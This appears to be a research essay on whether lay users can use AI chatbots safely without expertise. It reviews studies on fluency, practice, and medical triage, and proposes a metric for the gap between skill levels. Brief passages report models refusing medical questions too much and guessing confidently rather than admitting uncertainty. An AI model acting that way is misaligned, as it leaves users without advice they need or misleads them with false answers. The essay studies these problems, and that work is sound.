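# Whether safe use of AI can become independent of user expertise

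## What would it mean for AI to be safe without expert users?

People rely on many technologies, including print, without knowing how they work. Someone who looks up a train in a printed timetable usually knows nothing about typesetting or proofreading, but the train is nearly always there at the listed time. Many people now ask AI chatbots practical questions, such as when a train leaves, whether two medicines can be taken together, or what a letter from the tax office means. Whether they can do so safely without training is a question for the people who design, test and write laws about these systems.

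In a Wall Street Journal column, the science writer Matt Ridley set out the optimistic view of technology in general. He argued that everybody wants to understand a technology when it is new, but that it becomes a black box as it matures and people simply use it. Readers long ago stopped caring about quarto and octavo, the old page formats of printing, and Ridley thought it "quite unnecessary to understand how something works to make excellent use of it." The column dealt with microchips, cars and radios, which mostly do one job each, whereas a chatbot will try to answer almost anything.

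A reasonable standard for a chatbot would be that an ordinary person can act on its answers without knowing how the system produced them or having any special skill at asking questions. Harm should be rare, and about as rare as it would be for an expert. The user would still need some ability, since even a timetable takes some skill to read. Bradshaw's Guide, which covered Britain's railways from 1839, had a reputation for difficulty, and a competitor launched in 1853 arranged its contents alphabetically so that people could find their train more easily.

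### Some basic terms

Most chatbots run on a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as summarising and translating. The model writes an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It doesn't look anything up unless its developers have connected it to a search engine or a database.

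A hallucination is a false statement that a model states in the same confident tone as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to how developers train and grade models. Most tests give a lucky guess more credit than an admission of uncertainty, so models score better by guessing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and do things such as creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot can give a user the wrong train time, but an agent can also act on that mistake by buying the ticket.

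A lay user is a person who uses an AI system without training in how it works or in the subject they are asking about.

### Four meanings of "expertise"

People can mean quite different things when they say that AI needs expert users, and one everyday request can show the differences. Suppose a seventy-year-old woman takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, and has a sore knee. She asks an AI, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?"

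She might lack knowledge of internals, meaning an understanding of how an AI system is built and computes its output. This knowledge would be useful because she would know that the same question can produce different answers on different days, and that fluent prose is no evidence of truth. But she still wouldn't know whether a particular answer is right, and even the developers of a large model cannot fully trace why it produced a given sentence. Knowledge of internals is the closest match to knowing how printing works, and it is probably the easiest of the four for a user to do without.

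Operating skill is the ability to get good results by giving context, refining a request and pushing back. A practised user asking about a medicine would give her age, the dose, how many days she plans to take it and what else she takes, and would then ask what might change the answer. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that novices more often accept answers passively and more often have invisible failures, which are conversations that seem to end well but did not give the person what they needed. Writing ability matters too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) got lower-quality answers from a range of models when they put the same requests in weaker English.

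The woman also lacks domain knowledge, in this case knowledge of medicines. A pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, and that the danger grows when someone on lisinopril also takes a diuretic, or "water tablet". The woman takes one but doesn't mention it because she has no reason to think it matters. Operating skill might prompt her to give more context, but she would need domain knowledge to recognize which detail determines the answer.

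Finally, if the chatbot replies that an occasional dose is fine for most people, she has to decide what to do with that answer. Judgement of output is the ability to tell whether to accept it, check it or reject it. This ability overlaps with the other three but is distinct from them. A doctor in a hurry can accept an answer too quickly, while a cautious person who knows no pharmacology can still make it a rule to ask a pharmacist before acting on anything about medicines.

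People can have some of these abilities without the others. A retired nurse may know medicines well but never have used a chatbot, while a programmer may be experienced with chatbots but know little about medicines. Placing users on a single scale from "unskilled" to "skilled" is therefore a simplification, though a useful one for stating what it would take for safe use not to depend on expertise.

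### A definition with two conditions

Take one task and one AI system. Let *s* stand for a user's skill and *r(s)* for the rate of bad outcomes among users with that skill. The use of the system for that task is expertise-independent if:

1. *r(s)* lies below an accepted limit for every level of *s* found in the public, and
2. *r(s)* varies little with *s*, so the gap between the best-served and the worst-served users is small.

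The following numbers are invented, with a limit of 2%.

| System | Bad outcomes, experts | Bad outcomes, novices | Below 2% for everyone? | Small gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | No | No |
| B | 6% | 6% | No | Yes |
| C | 1% | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |

Only C meets the definition. B fails every group equally often, but at three times the allowed rate. A might look decent to experts who try it, and its average failure rate depends heavily on who the users are. If nine users in ten are novices, the average is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. If a company tests the same system on a panel with nine experts in ten, the average is 2.8%. The definition therefore applies the limit to each group and not to the average.

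The second condition, a small gap between novices and experts, matters even when everyone is below the limit. A fourth invented system might fail experts 0.1% of the time and novices 1.9%. It clears the limit, but a novice runs nineteen times the expert's risk. Safety still depends mostly on the user's skill, so a slightly harder task, or a group slightly less skilled than the one the testers recruited, could push the novice rate over the limit. How small the gap has to be is a judgement that depends on the harm. C's gap of half a percentage point means 5,000 extra bad outcomes in a million uses by novices, which is tolerable for dull restaurant choices but hard to defend for overdoses.

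Covering "every level of skill found in the public" is also demanding. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow people to use the chatbot ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's permission, or from a higher minimum age where a country sets one. For a product like that, the range of *s* includes schoolchildren's skill levels.

### Safe and correct are different things

The rate *r(s)* measures bad outcomes rather than wrong answers. A chatbot may correctly state the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and a user may still overdose by taking exactly that much along with a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. If a chatbot wrongly claims that two medicines clash, the harm depends on what the user does next. One user may lose ten minutes asking a pharmacist, while another may stop taking a medicine they need.

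Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions." The paracetamol case fits neither category very well, since the user meant no harm and the system worked as intended. Their definition of reliability has a related gap for lay users, because it requires only that a system consistently perform its function under the conditions its makers designed it for. If those conditions include a careful user who checks the output, a system can meet the definition and still fail people who don't check.

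*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a critique of medical AI testing, describes a study in Kenya in which a language model advised clinicians in sixteen primary-care clinics. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. Harmful recommendations still appeared in 7.8% of encounters, most often an unsuitable medicine, and the clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters. Yet follow-up found no patient who was worse off as a result. If the 99% and 7.8% figures cover the same encounters, most of the harmful advice must have agreed with the guidelines, which makes guideline agreement a poor test of whether advice is harmful. The users were trained clinicians, so the results are weak evidence of how lay people would have fared.

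An AI can also do harm by leaving out advice that a user needs. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a test built from 100 real cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the AI model, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a medical test the patient needed. A policy of doing nothing, scored for comparison, carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

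Given that last figure, a chatbot could not meet the definition by refusing every medical question. It would fail the first condition, and it is doubtful whether it would meet the second. All users would get the same output, but a nurse who meets a refusal knows where else to look and a lay user may not. Cases that doctors refer to specialists are more serious than most questions people ask at home, so the 37% would not carry over directly to those questions. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of dangerous omissions aimed mostly at lay users, suggests that models may refuse too much because training penalises dangerous statements heavily and omissions hardly at all.

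### Removing expertise or moving it

To support the view that nobody needs to understand the machines they use, Ridley cites a 1958 essay by the economist Leonard Read, in which a pencil says that no single person knows how to make it. The example is good, but it supports a narrower claim, that buyers don't need the expertise as long as other people have it. Pencils can be made because many people each know their own part of the job.

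The railway timetable works the same way, partly because of the law. In March 1855 a passenger used the Great Northern Railway's printed timetable to plan a journey from London to Peterborough and on to Hull. Another company had withdrawn the evening train to Hull, and the Great Northern knew this but kept issuing the timetable. The passenger missed an appointment and lost £5 10s. The following year an English court held the railway liable, so it was the railway's job to check that the train existed. The timetable's small print disclaimed responsibility for delays, but one of the judges observed that this did not help the company when the train had been taken off altogether.

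A very similar dispute arose over a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A customer booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly indicated that they could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website had the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded the customer $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

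OpenAI's terms put the burden on the user instead. The user "must evaluate Output for accuracy", may not treat it as a substitute for professional advice, and uses it at their "sole risk", except where the law forbids such a clause. To meet these terms, the woman with the sore knee would have needed the judgement she lacked when she asked. OpenAI's position is partly defensible, because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, on which the airline is the authority, while no company is the authority on everything people ask ChatGPT. Still, the terms depend on the user's expertise far more than the timetable does.

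A lay user might be relieved of the need for expertise in two ways. The need can disappear, as when software lets people undo any mistake without loss, so nobody has to foresee it. More often, the need moves elsewhere. If the chatbot itself asks the woman whether she takes a water tablet, the domain knowledge has moved from her to the system and the people who built and tested it. Some of the burden could also go to outside testers, professional bodies or courts. The user may not notice the difference, but it matters because relocated expertise has to be paid for and kept up, and because a mistake there reaches everybody at once, just as an error in a train timetable strands everyone who trusted it rather than one careless reader.

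### Why the answer may differ by task

The accepted limit can't be the same for every use. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so a failure rate that is acceptable for birthday poems would be unacceptable for drug advice. Tasks also differ in how much they demand of the user. Anyone can tell whether they like a poem, but few people can tell from the text alone whether a statement about kidneys is true. Some requests include all the information the AI needs, while others depend on a fact that only the user has and doesn't know to mention. Users also have time to reconsider a wrong answer before acting on it, but they can't reconsider an email that an agent has already sent.

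Expertise-independence therefore depends on both the system and the task. A tester could measure *r(s)* for questions about train times from Leeds and be fairly confident in the result, but "any question a person might have about their health" is much harder to test this way. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. A general chatbot works in such a domain, and its users don't say which task they are on. A conversation about a cake recipe can turn, one message later, into a question about a child's nut allergy, where the failure rate that was acceptable for recipes is far too high.

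## How much do results depend on who is using the AI?

The most direct way to measure *r(s)*, the rate of bad outcomes at each skill level, would be to give people of different skill the same task and the same AI, then count how often things go wrong for each group. A few experiments come close to this. Much of the other evidence comes from large logs of everyday use, in which people choose their own tasks and an AI usually grades the results. Estimating the gap in outcomes between skill levels from these logs takes some calculation and caution.

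### Fluent users have more failures and notice more of them

Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from anonymous people who shared their transcripts in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They sampled about 1,000 English-language conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, about 27,000 in total. Language models labelled each conversation for how fluent the user seemed, how hard the task was and whether anything had gone wrong. The main results cover the 20,969 conversations that remained after the researchers excluded two unusual clusters, one built around a viral recipe for writing image prompts and the other apparently from a bot in a gaming chat.

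The models detected at least one failure in 24% of the least fluent users' conversations and 64% of the most fluent users'. The higher rate doesn't by itself count against fluency, because the two groups had different kinds of failure. A failure is visible when something in the conversation reveals it, such as the user objecting or correcting the AI. Among the least fluent users' failures, 12% were visible and 85.6% invisible, compared with 59% and 22.1% among the most fluent users'. The rest were labeled "mixed".

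These percentages are shares of failures, and the two groups fail at very different rates. Multiplying each share by the group's failure rate gives the number of conversations of each kind in every hundred:

| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 76.0 | 36.0 |
| Visible failure | 2.9 | 37.8 |
| Mixed failure | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Invisible failure | 20.5 | 14.1 |

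About 21% of the least fluent users' conversations contain an invisible failure, compared with 14% for the most fluent. This fits the paper's headline that novices have invisible failures more often. But mixed conversations also contain something the user missed, and including them gives about 21% for the least fluent and 26% for the most fluent, which reverses the order. The headline is well supported as a claim about the share of their failures that novices miss, but not as a claim about how often users end a conversation with a problem they haven't noticed.

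The most fluent users also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. The coefficients of the paper's statistical model, which controls for difficulty, conversation length and subject area, imply that each step up the four-step fluency scale raises the odds of a failure-free conversation by about 12%, while each extra point of difficulty cuts those odds by about 40%. Fluency therefore seems to help, but over this range it matters less than the difficulty of the task. Fluency has a much larger effect on whether a failure is visible, with each step roughly doubling the odds.

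That last result follows partly from how the labels are defined. Pushing back counts as a sign of fluency and also makes a failure visible, so a user who objects to a bad answer scores on both measures. The fluency label also rates a single conversation, not the person, so an experienced programmer who only asks how to spell "bureaucracy" could easily be rated a novice.

The chatbots in the sample range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, all far behind current models, so the failure rates are out of date. Both authors work at a company, Bigspin AI (Potts is also at Stanford), and they urge firms that build AI products to encourage engagement even if it adds friction.

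### Does practice make people better at it?

If skill at using a chatbot matters, people should improve with practice. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, looked for this improvement in its Economic Index report *Learning curves*. Using conversations from one week in February 2026, it compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. It used Claude itself to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

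Longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Some of this gap came from the tasks they chose. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when the analysis also accounted for which Claude model people used, what they used it for and which country they were in.

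The four-point difference might come from practice. It might also come from self-selection, because people who sign up early for a new technology differ from those who come later, and many of them are programmers. Anthropic found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each year since sign-up. People don't gain a year of education from a year of chatting, so the early users probably differed from the start or had moved on to harder work.

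Survivorship bias could produce the same result, because people who get little out of a chatbot tend to stop using it and drop out of the data. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 70% of their conversations while the other half succeed in 50%. Together they average 60%. If 30 people from the weaker half quit within six months, the remaining 70 average about 64%. They would outperform a similar group of new users by about four points, even though no individual had improved.

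Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says its controls rule out only simple versions, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks. A better test would follow the same people from the day they sign up and keep those who quit in the analysis.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how to program

Time since sign-up is a crude measure of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure expertise more directly, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and repairs software from instructions in ordinary language. The sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026.

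Claude read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating is for the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can list the reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

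The study's strictest measure is verified success. Claude must judge that the user achieved their goal, and the transcript must contain hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions of the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or above. On a looser measure that counts partial success, 23% of novice sessions failed outright, compared with 8–9% of sessions rated intermediate or above. This failure rate is closer to what *r(s)* measures.

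Anthropic separately inferred people's occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and told the classifier not to treat programming itself as evidence of a programming job. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. On the looser measure, the rates were 89% and 88%.

Technical training thus added about five points, while a working grasp of the problem added thirteen or more. This favors the accountant more than a lay user, who by definition has neither. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so people don't need deep mastery, but lay users are at the novice end, where a lack of knowledge hurts results most.

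Experts also recover more often when something goes wrong. Among sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, 4% of novice sessions and 15% of expert sessions still reached verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, Anthropic estimates that the work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much on average as the work in novices', which suggests that experts were stuck on harder problems.

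The size of the expertise gap is open to doubt. If Claude has to keep correcting a user, the session will look like a novice's and will probably also go badly, so a bad session can lower the expertise rating, just as low expertise can cause a bad session. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical lawyers. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the software afterwards, so a novice who confirmed that a faulty script worked would count as a verified success. Potts and Sudhof call this kind of failure invisible.

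Over the seven months, success rates rose for software workers and for everyone else, but the gap between them stayed at five points. Although the period is short, this shows that results can improve for everyone without narrowing the gap between the best-served and worst-served users.

### Some experiments narrow the gap and others widen it

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that AI helped weaker performers catch up in customer support. The study used the staggered introduction of an AI assistant to compare the work of 5,172 agents with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, which accounts for part of the narrowing in the quality gap.

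The assistant was trained on the conversations of successful agents, and novices seem to have picked up those agents' habits from it. This doesn't happen in every call centre. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved interactions with customers but not the resolution of their problems, and disrupted the work of top performers.

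*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Among consultants given 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, AI raised the quality of their work by about 32% on average. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) adds that consultants who had scored in the bottom half on a baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since people who do badly on one test tend to do somewhat better on the next with or without help.

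The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but subtle details in the interview notes pointed to another, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, but there is no sign that the introduction helped. Graders who didn't know the right answer also found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

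This is a case of overreliance, or accepting AI output that is wrong or needed checking. It does not show that AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker consultants, because the loss is an average over all of them. It is worrying because the consultants were well-trained professionals working in their own field, and their domain knowledge did not reliably make them good judges of the output. However, the result comes from a single task and a 2023 model, and a current model might well solve that task.

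The clearest evidence that AI can widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers comes from Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned 640 small business owners in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or standard business guides, which hardly anyone appears to have used. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But the assistant made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been doing poorly, and may have made them over 15% better for owners of stronger businesses, though the second estimate is less certain.

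Stronger and weaker owners asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each. Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell strong businesses from weak ones, and it did no better than guessing, whether it used the owners' messages or the assistant's replies. The two groups differed in which suggestions they acted on. Weaker owners with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than weaker owners without it to mention cutting prices or advertising, which costs money and doesn't always bring in customers. Stronger owners picked more specific ideas, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

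### Who decides what to accept?

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, offer an explanation for both sets of results. They define the judgement burden as the expertise and effort a person must supply to tell usable AI output from unusable output. If users must do this sorting themselves, those who already know a lot will gain most. If somebody else has already done it, weaker users will gain most, because they receive knowledge they lacked without having to judge it. In the support centre, the developers had done much of the sorting by training the assistant on successful agents, whereas in Kenya the owners had to do it themselves.

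The quality of the AI's output seems to matter at least as much as who decides whether to use it. The consultants decided for themselves on both kinds of task, but AI helped them on one and harmed them on the other because its output was better on the first. In Dang and Nguyen's account, the burden depends both on who has to check the output and on how much its quality varies. When nearly all the advice is good, people can accept it uncritically without harm, and those who started with the least skill have the most to gain. When the AI makes a plausible mistake on the central question, even skilled people may follow it. Judgement helps most when good and bad suggestions arrive together and look alike, as they did in Kenya.

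The evidence is less clear on which abilities a user needs. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of learners, found that AI reduced the differences associated with grades and prior knowledge but opened a new one between those who were good at interacting with it and those who weren't. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with different levels of education did the same task, and the gap between them narrowed but didn't disappear, partly because some used the tool more effectively. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a small study of one contest, likewise found that skill with AI partly made up for missing domain knowledge.

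All three point to operating skill, but the Kenyan results don't. Otis and colleagues report in an online appendix that weekly use of ChatGPT before the experiment made no detectable difference, while the prior performance of the business clearly mattered. This may be because weekly use is a rough measure of skill. The assistant's design may also explain it. The team gave it background on small businesses in Kenya, told it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, and let owners ask for more detail by typing a number. The assistant therefore did much of the work that a practised user would otherwise do. Owners still had to choose among the suggestions, and knowing the business mattered for that choice.

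Dang and Nguyen's own experiment also took the choice away from the user. It was run in a compulsory first-year economics course at a British business school, with microeconomics in the first half and macroeconomics in the second. A single exam gave 50 marks to each half. In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half used Google's NotebookLM, a tool that works only from documents the user uploads, to produce a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions and a study guide with a quiz for each week's topic. A graduate teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything against the course materials and corrected or regenerated what was wrong. Students received this material labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half of the course had nothing comparable, and neither half did in 2023/24. Each year had 85 students, so the experiment covered 170 students and 340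 scores, one per student for each half.

In the half of the course with AI materials, the average mark rose by 0.73, from 34.12 to 34.85. In the half without them, it fell by 1.61, from 35.87 to 34.26. The estimated benefit is the difference between the two changes, 0.73 + 1.61 = 2.34 marks. More than two thirds of it comes from the fall in the half without AI materials. The estimate assumes that the half with AI materials would have fallen just as far without them, and one earlier year of data isn't enough to test that.

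The benefit went almost entirely to weaker students. About three quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of the class, and there was no detectable effect on the chance of reaching any mark above 31. The number of students below 30 marks, the 60% line that many British employers look for, fell from 20 to 9 in the half with AI materials and rose from 6 to 16 in the other half. As a share of the class, the relative improvement was 24.7 percentage points. Without the eight lowest scorers in the second half of the 2023/24 course, the average gain shrank to 1.41 marks and could plausibly have been chance, but the improvement at the 60% line was still about 20 percentage points.

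Students may also have moved revision time from the half without AI materials to the half with them. That would raise marks in the half with AI materials and lower them in the other, which is roughly what happened. Dang and Nguyen point out that students' marks in the two halves became more closely related, whereas a shift of effort should have made them less closely related. However, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

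The larger problem for the theory is that no group received the same materials unchecked. Weaker students may have gained because they had podcasts to replay and quizzes to practise on, whether or not anyone had checked them. The experiment is therefore consistent with the judgement-burden explanation but doesn't test it. Interviews and feedback from 36 students give the explanation some support, since several said they could stop worrying about made-up facts. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the teaching assistant.

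The assistant estimated that producing and checking the materials took about two and a half hours over five weeks, or less than two minutes per student. It took so little time per student because the whole class used the same podcasts and study guides, which only had to be checked once. A chatbot, by contrast, writes a new answer for each person who asks, and no tutor sees it before the student does.

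## Why do capable models give worse results in lay hands?

A chatbot may be able to solve a problem and still leave its user with the wrong answer. The user may leave out an important fact, the chatbot may reply badly to the facts it has, or the user may draw the wrong conclusion from a good reply. A medical trial from Oxford gives the best measure of how much these failures worsen results.

### The Oxford trial

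Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to deal with medical problems as if they had come up at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema.

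The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could talk as much as they liked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. Each participant did at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

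| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no detectable difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, and the estimate of 48% comes from that ratio. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities. All four groups together chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random picking, and every group tended to underestimate the problem's urgency.

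Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model working alone may well have listed more. But the same scoring applied to the control group, which still did better than the participants who used chatbots.

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found at least one in 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model. That rate is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full scenario, and the rate in participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower. In about half the cases where the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant apparently didn't write one down.

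The models accounted for more of the errors in choosing what to do than the users did. They were wrong 44% of the time when tested alone, and the error rate rose by roughly another 12 points when people used them. Whether someone goes to hospital matters more than whether they can name the illness, so the models' often-cited 94.9% accuracy at naming it makes them look more useful than they were.

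Developers often test medical chatbots with a second AI model playing the patient. Bean and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people, and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose the wrong one. People did no better in the scenarios where simulated patients were good at naming conditions. Medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

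The Oxford study collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the results appeared. No randomised trial seems to have tested lay people using 2026 models for medical questions. The closest study is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which took place in a primary care clinic, not in people's homes. Newer models have often been tested without lay users, but the Oxford results give reason to doubt that such tests predict the results lay users will get.

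### What the user tells the AI

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to the diagnosis.

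In the headache scenario, which described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of model inconsistency. But the model also wasn't told that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main things a doctor would ask about. Even without that detail, the advice was bad, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

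These participants had a written description that contained all the facts. Real patients have to notice the facts for themselves, perhaps while in pain, and decide which ones are worth typing. But they can also answer questions about their own bodies that the description doesn't cover, and they have more reason to try hard.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, define the preformulation gap as the distance between a patient's vague, played-down or misframed concern and a description of the problem that a clinician could use. Doctors close the gap by taking a history, and often they need little else to make a diagnosis. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Most tests of medical AI skip history-taking because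 they use cases that a doctor has already written up.

Their opening example is a message to ChatGPT in July 2026: "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The chatbot replied with advice about sipping fluids and eating toast, then a list of warning signs, and only at the end some questions, including one about major medical conditions. A sick person might well stop reading before reaching the questions. If the patient did reach them and mentioned a "sugar problem", a skipped insulin shot and strange breathing, the likely problem would be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

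Most people with diabetes know they have it. A harder case is a fact that the patient knows but has no reason to connect with the problem. Someone with a sore leg, for example, may not think to mention a recent long journey or a contraceptive pill. The woman with the sore knee likewise had no reason to mention her water tablet.

Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots ask for such facts by writing four cases that begin with an incomplete, misspelled message and reveal the danger over later turns. They ran each case once on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In the sore leg case, all three suggested treatment for a pulled muscle before asking anything that might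 reveal a blood clot.

The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt." All three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. So the models could respond appropriately when the first message sounded alarming, but a lay user who has misjudged the problem will often send one that sounds harmless. A short instruction to ask before advising removed the early self-care advice in all 12 runs, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away.

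These counts come from four cases run once each, so they show that chatbots can fail but not how often they do. Some early advice is also reasonable, since telling a person who is vomiting to sip water does little harm if the right questions follow. The situation is common, though. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

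### What the AI returns

Some of the Oxford chatbots' mistakes did not result from missing facts. One reply gave a user in Britain an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

Newer models do better but still make serious errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, and all three answered many questions accurately and safely. But they also sometimes told patients to seek less urgent care than they needed and made major safety errors, mostly in acute, high-risk cases.

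Lay users are especially at risk when a model doesn't have the answer and makes one up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tracks this with a test of factual questions. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), includes only questions that are hard for leading models, and models must answer them without a search engine or other tools. In autumn 2026 the firm's "hallucination rate" was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

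These figures are easy to misread. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The definition is:

*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)*

The rate measures how often a model guesses. It covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

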